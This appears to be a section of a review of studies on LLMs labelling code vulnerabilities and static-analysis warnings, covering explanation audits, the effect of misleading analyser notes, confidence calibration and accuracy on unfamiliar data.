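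The amount of surrounding code is likely to matter a lot. A model that sees only an excerpt has to guess what the other functions do, and each guess can become an unverifiable claim. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an older example with GPT-4o. The model labelled a repaired function as vulnerable because it assumed that the function's call to `erealloc`, which requests more memory, could fail and return an empty pointer. In fact, `erealloc` stops the whole program on failure, but the prompt did not include its code. A careful person with the same excerpt might have made the same assumption.

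Missing context can also lead to the right label for the wrong reason. In the original, vulnerable version of that function, a variable was too small to hold the length of a long message. The model missed this and instead flagged a line that assumes messages have at least 12 bytes. That assumption was valid, but again the excerpt did not show why.

The manual audit also measured whether the model named the right type of flaw, which is closer to the measure in *Beyond True or False*. GPT-5.5 did so for 16% of the vulnerable functions. Its accuracy of 60% and false alarm rate of 49% imply that it labelled about 69% of those functions as vulnerable, so in roughly three out of four correct "vulnerable" verdicts, it named the wrong type or none. The other three models did no better. This result is worse than either headline figure, although a model that names the wrong type may still point to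 the right line.

The gap between 30% and 60% is therefore not evidence that newer models explain their labels worse than older ones. Testing that would require running both groups of models on the same functions and using the same definition.

### How VERA checks an explanation

Having two experts read every explanation is too slow for thousands of labels, and free text is hard to check automatically. Hu and colleagues built VERA, a system that makes the model write its reasoning in a fixed format and then audits it.

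In their example, a function removes an entry from a cache. It first calls `cache_remove`, which takes the entry out of an index but doesn't free its memory, although an outdated comment suggests that it does. The function later frees the memory and then reads the entry's name for a log message, which is a use-after-free. The model gave the correct verdict, but it relied on the comment, claimed that `cache_remove` had already freed the memory, and put the error on the next line.

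VERA asks the model for a record with four parts:

1. The pointers involved, and every operation that allocates, releases or uses their memory.
2. A trace of how each piece of memory changes state along each path through the function, for example from "allocated" to "freed".
3. An assessment for each type of flaw.
4. The final verdict.

It then runs eight checks on the record. Fixed rules carry out most of them, and an LLM handles those that depend on meaning.

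| Check | What it looks for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Variables or operations that are missing from the record or absent from the code | Rules |
| Assumptions | Claims that the code does not support, such as what another function does | LLM |
| Paths | Steps on a path that the record never declared | Rules |
| Dead code | Steps in code that can never run | Rules |
| Completeness | Skipped operations on a variable that the trace follows | Rules |
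| State changes | Changes that no operation causes, or that come in the wrong order | Rules |
| Aliases | Two pointers to the same memory with different states | LLM |
| Verdict | A conclusion that contradicts the trace or the assessments | Both |

In the cache example, the scope check finds that the record omits the real release of the memory and the later read. The assumptions check flags the claim about `cache_remove`. The state-change check rejects the step from "allocated" to "freed", because nothing at that point releases the memory.

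None of VERA's eight checks requires a reference explanation, so VERA can run on code that nobody has labelled. For the same reason, it does not establish whether the function is vulnerable. A record can pass all eight checks and still contain the wrong verdict if the decisive code lies outside the excerpt.

To test the checks, the researchers planted known errors in otherwise sound records. The rules for paths, state changes and verdicts caught all the errors they targeted. The scope check caught between 53% and 68%, depending on the type of flaw. The assumptions check, which comes closest to detecting invented evidence, was unreliable. With GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it caught 20% to 55% of the planted assumptions. With Mistral Large, it caught at least 90% but also raised false alarms on up to 12% of the records that had a different error.

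According to the abstract, VERA "exposes 87% of reasoning errors" that LLM judges of free text miss. In the results section, this figure comes from comparing VERA's rule-based checks with a weaker judge, an LLM that read a free-form explanation as a whole. In 86.8% of the cases where VERA found an error, the LLM judge found nothing wrong. The figure is therefore not the share of all errors that VERA catches, and it excludes the assumptions and alias checks.

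The 87% is hard to interpret even as a comparison between judges, because VERA audited structured records while the other judge read free text, and the same mistake may not have been present in both. The paper's own agreement figures also imply a lower rate for whole records, at most 59% to 78% depending on the judge, so the 87% may count individual checks instead. The result still supports the narrower claim that an LLM reading a fluent explanation often overlooks contradictions that a simple rule would find. In one case, a record showed a null pointer being assigned and then used in the next step, yet marked that type of flaw as absent. VERA caught the contradiction, while the LLM judge praised the analysis for tracing all the relevant paths.

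### Accurate statements, wrong judgments

Liu and Gao expected that models misread program structure and that static analysis could correct them. In a preliminary test, they had the model deepseek-chat work out step by step what short Python programs would print. They extracted 1,257 factual claims from its reasoning and checked them automatically. None of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. The rest concerned values during a run, such as how often a loop repeats, and the error rate for these was 3.0% on one set of programs and 0.4% on the other.

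They then had the same model label 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C functions. It got both labels right for only 10 pairs. The researchers read its answers and found that its statements about individual lines were almost always accurate. It erred by overlooking something or misjudging it, and in several cases it dropped a correct judgment because a note from the analyser suggested otherwise.

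The result of 0 out of 337 does not refute the other two studies, because it comes from one model and from short programs that contain everything needed to understand them. A model has more room to make false claims about C functions that depend on code elsewhere. Ignoring evidence against a conclusion was also one of the most frequent failures in Lu and colleagues' data. But misreadings of the code were frequent there too, so models may not describe harder code accurately.

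### True and false notes from an analyser

The preliminary tests led Liu and Gao to ask how a model uses information from a static analysis tool, and whether it detects when that information is false. They tested eleven model configurations from four vendors on 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions and collected 16,572 answers, though not every model labelled every pair.

The researchers wrote an analyser that lists the risky operations in a function and notes which conditions the code guarantees for each one and which it does not. They then added false notes of two kinds. They attached *false assurances*, which state that a missing check exists, to vulnerable functions. One stated that line 12 checks a number before the program uses it, when line 12 contains only `return -1;`. They attached *false alarms*, which state that an existing check is missing, to repaired functions.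 The model could refute the false notes by reading the function. The researchers always compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, so the mere presence of notes could not explain a change in the labels.

Showing all of the true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. With false assurances, deepseek-chat found 64% of the vulnerable functions, down from 75% with true notes. False alarms raised, rather than lowered, the share of repaired functions that the model correctly called safe, from 67% to 79%. The model's answers suggest that claims that a check was missing made it search for the check, which it usually found, while claims that the check existed often ended the search.

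Accuracy is an imperfect measure of this effect, because a false alarm cannot do much to a model that already flags nearly everything. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moves labels towards its own claim:

shift from assurances = P("safe" | false assurance) − P("safe" | true notes)

shift from alarms = P("vulnerable" | false alarm) − P("vulnerable" | true notes)

The asymmetry is the first shift minus the second. If a model followed both kinds of note equally, it would be zero.

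They devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. False assurances moved labels towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The asymmetry was 0.16 after rounding (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven models. For four of the seven, false assurances significantly reduced the share of vulnerable functions found, by 13 to 19 percentage points. No false alarm significantly reduced accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

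The effect is real, but its size varies by model and by set of functions. On a later set, deepseek-chat dropped only six points, which could have been chance. Qwen-plus, an Alibaba model that had seemed unaffected at first, dropped 11 points on that set.

A possible explanation is that false assurances are harder to refute, since showing that a check is absent takes more work than finding one. To test this, the researchers asked deepseek-chat to check each note as a separate task. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually identify a false assurance but often did not check for one. Some difference in difficulty remained, since it refuted every false claim in 36 of 57 vulnerable functions, compared with 48 of their 57 repaired versions.

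### Checking the notes in a separate call

Telling the model to be careful did not work reliably. The best instruction presented each assurance as a claim to verify. It raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, and the smaller rise could have been chance. Liu and Gao chose this instruction because it did best on the first set, which probably exaggerated its effect there.

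Two separate calls worked better. In the first, the model only checks the notes, marking each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quoting the line that decides it. In the second, it labels the function, and the prompt lists the refuted claims under a heading that says the code contradicts them. During development, listing the refuted claims this way helped by 13 points, while leaving them out helped by 6.

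The researchers fixed this method in advance and tested it once on 300 new pairs. Under false assurances, deepseek-chat found 66% of vulnerable functions, up from 54%, and accuracy with true notes did not change. The rise for qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, was not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of calls, and its benefit is clear for only one model so far.

This remedy is also more convincing than the evidence-first prompt of Fahad and colleagues, because the misleading notes contained no instruction to choose a particular label. Both experiments suggest that when a labelling prompt includes results from another tool, a statement that the code is safe needs checking at least as much as a warning does.

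### Does the reason matter if only the label counts?

A researcher who counts vulnerable functions may never read the model's explanations, since correct labels give a correct count regardless of how the model arrived at them.

Throwing out labels with flawed explanations might not improve the count either. Hu and colleagues found flaws about as often behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones. Both groups failed the state-change check in 39% of cases, and their failure rates differed by no more than five percentage points on any check. This may be partly because VERA is very strict. The agreement figures imply that it found at least one error in more than nine out of ten records, so a failed audit is weak evidence that a particular label is wrong.

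The model's reason for a label matters more when the researcher wants to use the model on code that has no reference labels. The researcher then has to assume that the accuracy measured on the test set will carry over to the new code, and labels that were right by luck give little support for that assumption. For example, if somebody fixes the faulty `strncpy` call, a model that based its label on the `sprintf` would probably give the same label again. Lu and colleagues found that even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs, and that most models' reasoning also got worse when the researchers rewrote code without changing what it does.

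Some datasets also record the type of flaw or the line that causes it, so part of the LLM's explanation becomes a label too. Accuracy on "vulnerable" or "safe" is a poor guide to the quality of these extra labels. In the manual audit, GPT-5.5 got 60% of the "vulnerable" or "safe" verdicts right, but it gave the correct type of flaw for only 16% of the vulnerable functions.

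## Does an LLM's confidence separate right labels from wrong ones?

Using an LLM's confidence values to find wrong labels would take less work than having an expert read the model's explanations. If wrong labels tend to have low confidence, people can check the low-confidence labels and accept the rest. In the experiments so far, confidence often ranks labels better than chance would, but many of the labels with the highest confidence are still wrong, and on some tasks confidence is almost useless for telling right labels from wrong ones.

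### Three sources of confidence

An LLM's confidence in a label can be calculated from the probabilities it assigns to tokens, the short pieces of text that make up its reply. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each permitted label, then divides the chosen label's product by the sum of the products for all permitted labels. For example, if a model would answer "vulnerable" with probability 0.45 and "safe" with probability 0.15, and the other 0.40 belongs to replies that the prompt does not allow, its confidence in "vulnerable" is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. In the paper's tests, this value separated right answers from wrong ones better than the undivided probability did, for every model and task.

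Token probability measures how likely the wording is, which can differ greatly from the chance that the content is right. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks, then tested and attacked the programs. GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities implied a confidence of about 0.95, but fewer than 15% of its programs worked and withstood the attack. The gap may be smaller for labels, which are much shorter than programs. But if the model writes its reasoning before the label, that reasoning can push the label's probability close to 1 even when it is wrong.

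Many providers also withhold these probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 language models through online services, and none returned usable probabilities.

Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a number. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which models tuned on human feedback stated confidence scores that were more reliable than their output probabilities. GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence in the security of its programs averaged between 0.5 and 0.6, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. That is closer to the truth than 0.95 but still far too high. Part of the remaining gap comes from the scoring, which counted programs that failed their functional tests as insecure even though the prompt told the model to assume that they passed.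 A stated number is also generated text, and Siddiq and colleagues warn that it may reflect habits of language rather than real uncertainty.

Researchers can also ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that give the most common label as the confidence. If nine answers out of ten are "vulnerable", the confidence is 0.9. This detects inconsistent answers, but a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1. The confidence also depends on the model's settings. In *Beyond prompting*, Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato (2025) asked Llama-2 each question ten times with its randomness set to zero, and the answer never changed. When they asked directly for a verdict, about half of the verdicts were wrong.

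Siddiq and colleagues used repeated sampling to score confidence as the share of 20 programs that passed the tests. This score matched the test results almost perfectly, but only because they calculated it from those results. A researcher whose items have no reference labels could not calculate it.

### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises how far confidence is from the share of correct labels. It sorts the labels into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

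ECE = Σ (labels in bin / all labels) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model labels 100 functions. It gives 80 labels a confidence of 0.95, and 60 of them are correct. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.60, and 10 are correct. Accuracy is 75% in the larger group and 50% in the smaller one, so the gaps are 0.20 and 0.10:

ECE = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18

Under selective prediction with a threshold of 0.9, the researcher accepts the 80 labels with a confidence of 0.95 and defers the other 20 to a person. Accuracy rises from 70% for all 100 labels to 75% for the accepted ones, so confidence values can be useful for ranking labels even when they are as badly calibrated as these.

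The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The score in this example is 0.234, barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every label a confidence of 0.5.

The table compares the example with three other ways to assign confidence to 100 labels, 70 of which are correct.

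| Confidence values | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy of the most confident group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 80 labels (60 correct), 0.60 for 20 (10 correct) | 0.18 | 0.23 | 75% |
| The same groups, at 0.75 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 0.70 for every label | 0 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 0.95 for the 70 correct labels, 0.85 for the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.22 | 100% |

The last row has the worst calibration error but the best ranking, since a threshold of 0.9 would remove every mistake. The row above it has perfect calibration but the same confidence for every label, so it provides no ranking. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a constant value like this to argue that calibration alone is not enough. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, but the ranking still needs a separate check, because the constant value gets a slightly better Brier score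 than the perfect ranking.

Good calibration can also hide errors that follow a pattern. In an example from *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), every answer has a confidence of 0.8 and 80% of the answers are correct, but all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. The calibration error is zero, even though a simple check of the units would find every mistake.

### Recalibrating seven code models

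Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested both calibration and ranking on two software engineering tasks. They fine-tuned seven models on labelled examples of each task. The models labelled C functions from two open-source projects as vulnerable or clean, and programs from a coding competition site as having no defect or one of three kinds of defect. On vulnerability, the models were right 60% to 64% of the time, compared with about 54% of the dataset for always giving the more common label. On defects, they were right 76% to 85% of the time.

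The researchers compared thirteen signals of uncertainty. The simplest is the probability of the chosen label. Others use the gap between the two most probable labels, the spread of probability across all labels, or the variation between several trained copies of a model.

They also applied three recalibration methods, which use validation data to learn how to convert raw scores into more realistic ones. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression fits a step-shaped curve that never reverses direction.

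To measure how well confidence ranks right labels above wrong ones, they plotted the accuracy of the remaining labels as they rejected more of the least certain ones. The area under this curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates.

| | Vulnerability labels | Defect labels |
|---|---|---|
| ECE before recalibration | 0.02 to 0.49 | Up to 0.72 |
| ECE after Platt scaling or isotonic regression | Often below 0.09 | Commonly below 0.10 |
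| Area under the accuracy curve before recalibration | 0.68 to 0.75 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Change in area after recalibration | Usually marginal | Usually marginal |

Some of the largest calibration errors come from signals that are not naturally read as probabilities. The largest, 0.72, came from mutual information, which the researchers subtracted from 1 to get a confidence score. The probability of the chosen label also had calibration errors. In the bin with the largest gap, confidence and accuracy differed by 4 to 25 percentage points on vulnerability labels and by 9 to 38 points on defect labels, depending on the model. That bin was not necessarily the one with the highest confidence.

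An area of 0.75 means that about 25% of the accepted vulnerability labels were wrong, averaged over all rejection rates, and an area of 0.68 means about 32%. For defect labels, the error rates are 7% to 12%. These averages only approximate the error rate above a fixed confidence, which a researcher would need to set a threshold and which Rathnasuriya and Yang do not tabulate.

The area depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence ranks correct labels above wrong ones. CodeBERT, a small model from the study, labelled 63% of the functions correctly. With that accuracy, random confidence would give an area of about 0.63, and a perfect ranking would give about 0.92. The observed area was 0.754, a little less than halfway between the two, so using confidence to find errors helped but missed many.

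Recalibration hardly changed this. For one of CodeBERT's signals, isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 0.129 to 0.022, but the area stayed near 0.754. This is because temperature scaling and Platt scaling change the confidence values but normally keep their order, so a researcher who accepts the top 80% of labels accepts the same ones as before. In the earlier example, replacing 0.95 with 0.75 and 0.60 with 0.50 removes the calibration error, but the larger group still contains its 20 wrong labels.

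Isotonic regression can even make it harder to choose which labels to defer, because it may convert different scores to the same value. If scores of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97 all become 0.80, a researcher can no longer use them to decide which of those labels to defer first. Rathnasuriya and Yang call this bucket collapse.

Temperature scaling did not reliably improve calibration. It raised the calibration error from 0.146 to 0.203 for the probability CodeBERT assigned to its chosen vulnerability label.

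Recalibration can still help researchers estimate how many labels are wrong. If an LLM gives 80 labels a confidence of 0.95 but only 75% are correct, a researcher will expect 4 errors and get 20. After recalibration, the researcher knows to expect about 20 and can decide whether that is acceptable. Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend setting a limit on errors among accepted labels, choosing the confidence threshold on validation data, and then testing it on separate data without further changes. The limit should reflect the harm that errors cause in the task. In security work, for instance, labelling a vulnerable function safe usually does more harm than raising a false alarm.

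These models have at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers trained them for these two tasks, so the error rates are weak evidence of how large models perform when they label from a prompt. But the argument about order applies to any model, because it depends only on how recalibration changes the scores.

### What "uniform confidence" meant in the Hamburg study

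Hinrichs and colleagues conclude that models answer with the same confidence whether or not they are right. They gave 154 Java methods, half vulnerable and half repaired, to GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. They asked about each method in 40 ways and repeated each prompt ten times, which produced 123,200 responses. One researcher spent 350 hours assigning verdicts to the responses, using software that applied the same verdict to identical responses.

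The study compared the length and readability of right and wrong responses, but did not collect a confidence value. The table gives GPT-3.5's average response length when the prompt asked directly for a verdict.

| GPT-3.5's verdict | Length when right | Length when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 1,472 characters | 1,493 characters |
| Not vulnerable | 1,004 characters | 1,025 characters |

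The model wrote longer responses when it reported a vulnerability, but their length was about the same whether the report was right or wrong. Readability did not separate right from wrong either. This is good evidence that a long, detailed answer is no more trustworthy than a short one, but length is a weak proxy for confidence. Hedging, such as "the code might be vulnerable", would be a more direct sign. However, the researcher who assigned the verdicts counted such responses as "vulnerable", the same as firm statements, so we cannot tell from the results whether hedged answers were wrong more often.

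With the direct prompts, GPT-3.5 also did little better than guessing, so there was little for any signal to detect. About 52% of its verdicts were right on a set where guessing would get 50%. A shorter test with two newer models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, gave similar results. About half of the methods they called vulnerable really were.

### Accepted labels in a search annotation study

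*Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) examines the use of LLMs' stated confidence to decide which labels to accept, though outside software engineering. The study used 1,034 multiple-choice questions that a search engine shows to clarify a vague query. People had already rated these questions from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, rated them again and stated their confidence.

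The system accepted the models' majority rating if their average confidence was high and their confidence values were close together. Otherwise, it used the human rating. The second condition compares only confidence, so four models equally sure of different ratings could pass it. The researchers chose the thresholds using a tenth of the data.

They report that this reduced human effort by 24% to 45%, and that the final ratings agreed with the human ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.76 to 0.85 (a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more). But some of the final ratings are the human ratings themselves, which match automatically, so all the mismatches must be among the ratings that the system accepted from the models. For overall preference, the system accepted about 465 of the 1,034 final ratings from the models, and 239 final ratings differ from the human rating. Only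 about 226 of the 465 accepted ratings, or 49%, therefore matched.

The study's counts of matches and mismatches allow the same calculation for every quality. The last column shows how often the best single model matched people on all items, with no filter.

| Quality rated | Accepted from the models | Weighted kappa, human ratings included | Accepted ratings that match people (estimate) | Best single model, all items |
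|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 45% | 0.76 | 49% | 39% |
| Overall quality | 26% | 0.78 | 47% | 52% |
| Coverage of the query | 26% | 0.84 | 29% | 39% |
| Diversity of the options | 24% | 0.85 | 32% | 36% |
| Order of the options | 30% | 0.79 | 40% | 40% |

The accepted ratings matched people more often than the best single model did across all items only for preference. The lack of improvement elsewhere may not be due to confidence alone, since weaker models could outvote a better one in the majority vote. Many mismatches were also small, and on preference about three quarters were off by one point. Still, the high kappas mainly reflect the human ratings mixed in with the model ratings, and they do not show that high confidence identified reliable labels.

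### Why GPT-4's probabilities could still help

These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding by Ahmed and colleagues that GPT-4's output probability helped select labels, because the studies used different signals. Ahmed and colleagues used the probability of the label itself, the Hamburg study measured the style of the response, and Tavakoli and Zamani averaged the confidence numbers that several models stated. The failure of one signal does not show that the others fail.

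The tasks differed too. GPT-4 came close to human-level agreement on several of its tasks, while the models in Hamburg were close to guessing. It is easier to rank right labels above wrong ones when a model gets the simple items right and struggles with the rest than when it guesses throughout.

The findings are also compatible if selecting labels by confidence can reduce the error rate without making the accepted labels reliable. In the worked example, deferring the less confident labels removes 10 of the 30 errors, but a quarter of the accepted labels are still wrong, so researchers could reasonably disagree about how useful the selection is. Comparing token probability, stated confidence and repeated sampling on the same labels would show how much the results depend on the confidence measure. The three studies don't isolate this effect because they also differ in task, prompt and models.

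### Confidence in current models

Ibrahim and Zaki recently tested prompted labelling, although on social science tasks. They had 19 LLMs, including current GPT-5.6 and Claude models, label 7,977 texts in 18 tasks, such as detecting a writer's stance or level of empathy. Each model stated a confidence from 0 to 100.

The 19 LLMs were compared with Jev, a commercial "decision model" released in September 2026, which returns a probability for every permitted label instead of text. Jev's median calibration error was 0.157 across the 15 tasks used for the main comparison. Sixteen of the LLMs did worse. The other three, all Claude models, did better, and the best had a median error of 0.066. Some current models can therefore state fairly realistic confidence, but most of those tested could not.

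The accuracy of Jev's most confident labels depended heavily on the task. On the median task, 81.5% of labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct, while the researchers had predicted at least 85%. These labels covered 38% of the items. On the empathy task, only 38.3% of the labels above 0.9 were correct, barely more than the base rate of 37.1%.

Confidence was still useful for deciding which items to send to an LLM. Keeping Jev's confident labels and using an LLM for the rest matched or exceeded the LLM's accuracy at a quarter to half of the cost. However, Ibrahim and Zaki advise researchers to validate the confidence values separately for each concept they want to label.

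A newer model is not necessarily a safer choice. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured Brier scores, where lower is better, on questions with known answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's 2.5 models. Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating 50% confidence every time. In every family, larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Within the GPT-5 family, the standard and high reasoning settings scored 0.117 and 0.121, while the low setting scored 0.141. Brier scores also depend on how many answers are right, so these differences do not come from calibration alone.

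*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A threshold that works on simple warnings may therefore admit too many errors on difficult ones. Siddiq and colleagues found a similar shift between self-contained programs and repairs in real projects with many files. The calibration error of GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence rose from 0.41 to 0.70, and the share of its outputs that were insecure despite a confidence of at least 0.8 rose from 17% to 83%. The cause of the increase is uncertain because the two sets also differed in task and programming languages, but a threshold chosen on the first set would have failed on the second.

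## Do LLM labels get worse on unfamiliar inputs?

LLMs label some datasets much less accurately than others, so an accuracy score from one dataset may not hold for another. Researchers often attribute the difference to unfamiliar inputs. The experiments give good evidence that accuracy drops but much weaker evidence for that explanation, because the datasets also differ in their code, their rules or the size of the problem.

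### Why unfamiliarity is hard to establish

Researchers cannot directly check whether an input is out of distribution if the model's training data are secret. An input can also be familiar in one respect and new in another. For example, a Java file may appear many times in training without a static analysis warning about it. Or the training data may include the warning but not the coding standard that a particular team applies.

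Researchers therefore use stand-ins for unfamiliarity, but each of these can lower a model's score for other reasons too.

| Stand-in | Example | Another reason for a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Warnings from a company's own code | The code may be harder to judge |
| Data newer than the model | Functions written after the training data end | Newer code may pose harder questions |
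| Rewritten code with unchanged behaviour | The same program with new variable names and useless extra lines | The rewritten program may be harder for anyone to read |
| A local labelling convention | A team that requires comments only on public methods | The convention may be vague |
| Rare or high-dimensional problems | Tuning a database with 38 settings | There are far more combinations to search |

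Testing a model on data from after its training cutoff (the date of its latest training data) requires a control, because newer data may also be harder to label. Suppose an older model correctly labels 85% of warnings from before its cutoff and 75% of warnings from after it. A newer model, whose training data cover both periods, correctly labels 88% and 84% of the same two batches. Based on the newer model's 4-point drop, about 4 points of the older model's 10-point drop probably come from harder warnings, which leaves 6 points that unfamiliarity could explain.

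None of the experiments below compares LLM labels on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Deshapriya and colleagues chose their models from the ranking of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that uses recent problems to keep training data out of the test. But the warnings in their own study concern older code. They downloaded the Tomcat source in December 2023, and all three models date from 2025.

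### Four sets of newly labelled warnings

Deshapriya and colleagues describe their four sets of warnings as unseen by the models. This is plausible for the labels, which the researchers assigned themselves. But the code came from Stack Overflow and Tomcat's public repository, so it may well have been in the models' training data.

The table shows the range of results across the three models tested: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B. The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for labels no better than random guesses and 1 for perfect labels. It is harder to inflate by always choosing the more common label.

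| Tool and code | Warnings | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the more common label | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMD, Stack Overflow | 139 | 89–95% | 71% | 0.77–0.91 |
| PMD, Tomcat | 117 | 61–68% | 62–63% | 0.20–0.30 |
| SonarQube, Stack Overflow | 150 | 88–89% | 80% | 0.59–0.68 |
| SonarQube, Tomcat | 298 | 83–91% | 85–87% | 0.35–0.53 |

(Two cells in the fourth column give a range because the paper's tables imply slightly different numbers of false alarms.)

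All four sets of labels were new, so novelty alone cannot explain why accuracy was about 30 points higher on the first set than on the second. Novelty might still have lowered all four scores. Testing this would require a comparable set that the models had already seen with its labels.

On the PMD warnings from Tomcat, the models did little or no better than a script that always answers "false alarm". o4-mini's score of 91% on the SonarQube warnings from Tomcat is also misleading, because most of those warnings were genuine and the model recognised only 38% of the false alarms, which a developer would want it to filter out.

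The scores also don't estimate accuracy on all the warnings the tools report, because the researchers dropped every rule that had produced no false alarms in their sample. For PMD on Tomcat, this cut 536 warnings to 117 and raised the share of false alarms from 13% to about 62%.

### The same rules on two sources of code

Some rules appear in both the Stack Overflow and Tomcat sets, which allows a closer comparison. The Law of Demeter is a rule against reaching through one object to access another, as in `order.getCustomer().getAddress()`. A "magic number" is an unexplained value in the code, such as 86400.

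| Rule | Correct on Stack Overflow | Correct on Tomcat |
|---|---|---|
| Comments required (PMD) | 92–97% of 105 | 73–79% of 52 |
| Law of Demeter (PMD) | 90% of 10 | 47–58% of 45 |
| Consistent indentation (SonarQube) | 98–99% of 105 | 88–98% of 252 |
| No magic numbers (SonarQube) | 64–67% of 42 | 33–67% of 21 |

On PMD warnings, o4-mini's accuracy was 95% on the Stack Overflow set and 63% on the Tomcat set. The Tomcat set contains many more Law of Demeter warnings, but the different mix of rules accounts for only roughly 7 of the 32 points. If o4-mini had labelled Tomcat's comment and Law of Demeter warnings as accurately as those from Stack Overflow, its accuracy on the Tomcat set would have been about 88%. Most of the rest of the gap comes from lower accuracy on the same two rules. This estimate relies heavily on the ten Law of Demeter warnings from Stack Overflow.

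Tomcat is a well-known project with public code, so it is unlikely to be unfamiliar input. The difference between short snippets and full source files seems more relevant. Whether a call breaks the Law of Demeter can depend on where an object came from, and the code that shows this may be many lines away. However, the researchers included the lines connected to each flagged line, and found no necessary lines missing when they checked the excerpts by hand.

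The reference labels might also be less reliable for Tomcat. The researchers measured agreement on 115 warnings, all from the Stack Overflow sets.

The rule descriptions in the prompt can leave borderline cases open, so another possible cause is that the annotators may have settled those cases by a local convention the model had no access to.

Older machine learning classifiers that the researchers trained on their own labels provide some support for this. Several did better than the LLMs, mainly on the three sets other than PMD on Stack Overflow. They had learned from examples of how this team labels warnings, whereas the LLM prompts contained no solved examples. Adding examples from the same team to the prompts would help show how much of the gap comes from the labeling convention. However, the trained classifiers may also have picked up shortcuts, since a few rules produced most of the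 warnings.

### Debate and repeated sampling

Deshapriya and colleagues also tried two methods that use several model calls for each label. In repeated sampling, they gave the model the same prompt five times and took the majority label. In a debate, three separate calls to the model acted as prosecutor, defender and critic, and a fourth made the decision. For each tool, the researchers ran both methods on the rule that had produced the most errors.

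| Rule | Model | One prompt | Repeated sampling | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of Demeter (55 warnings) | OpenReasoning | 51% | 38% | 33% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 60% | 33% |
| | o4-mini | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Magic numbers (63 warnings) | OpenReasoning | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 62% | 60% |
| | o4-mini | 54% | 65% | 67% |

Only o4-mini improved, and only on magic numbers, where the differences between its three results could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Debate made Gemini significantly worse on the Law of Demeter. With o4-mini, repeated sampling cost five times as much as a single prompt, and debate cost four times as much.

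A majority vote removes errors that vary from one answer to the next. If Gemini had a 64% chance of being right each time and its five answers were independent, the vote would be right about 75% of the time. The observed 60% suggests that Gemini mostly repeated its mistakes, as it would if it read the rule differently from the researchers. (The calculation treats all the warnings as equally difficult, which they probably weren't.)

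These methods rarely helped on two rules that the models found difficult. The paper concludes that the methods do not help when the data are unfamiliar to the model, but the experiment can't show that unfamiliarity was the reason, because it included no familiar dataset for comparison.

### Public benchmarks and real projects

Deshapriya and colleagues review several earlier studies that compared public benchmarks with real projects, and argue that models may have memorised the benchmarks. But the benchmarks and projects also differ in ways that can change the scores without any memorisation.

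Wen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT label warnings as genuine or false. The warnings came from real C and C++ software and from the Juliet test suite, a public collection of small artificial programs with planted flaws. Precision, the share of warnings labelled genuine that were genuine, was 75% to 88% on Juliet. On the real software it was 40% to 66%, even with solved examples in the prompt.

Precision depends heavily on the share of warnings that are genuine. About 84% of the Juliet warnings were genuine, compared with only 13 of the 749 from the embedded operating systems in the study. A labeller that keeps 95% of genuine warnings and wrongly keeps 20% of false ones would have a precision of 96% on the first mix and 8% on the second, even though it is equally good at telling genuine warnings from false ones in both.

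Chen and colleagues (2024) report near-perfect results on Juliet with the open model Qwen2.5-32B. On real projects, their system recognised 37 of 43 confirmed false alarms. That sample contained no confirmed genuine warnings, so the result does not show whether the system would also dismiss real defects.

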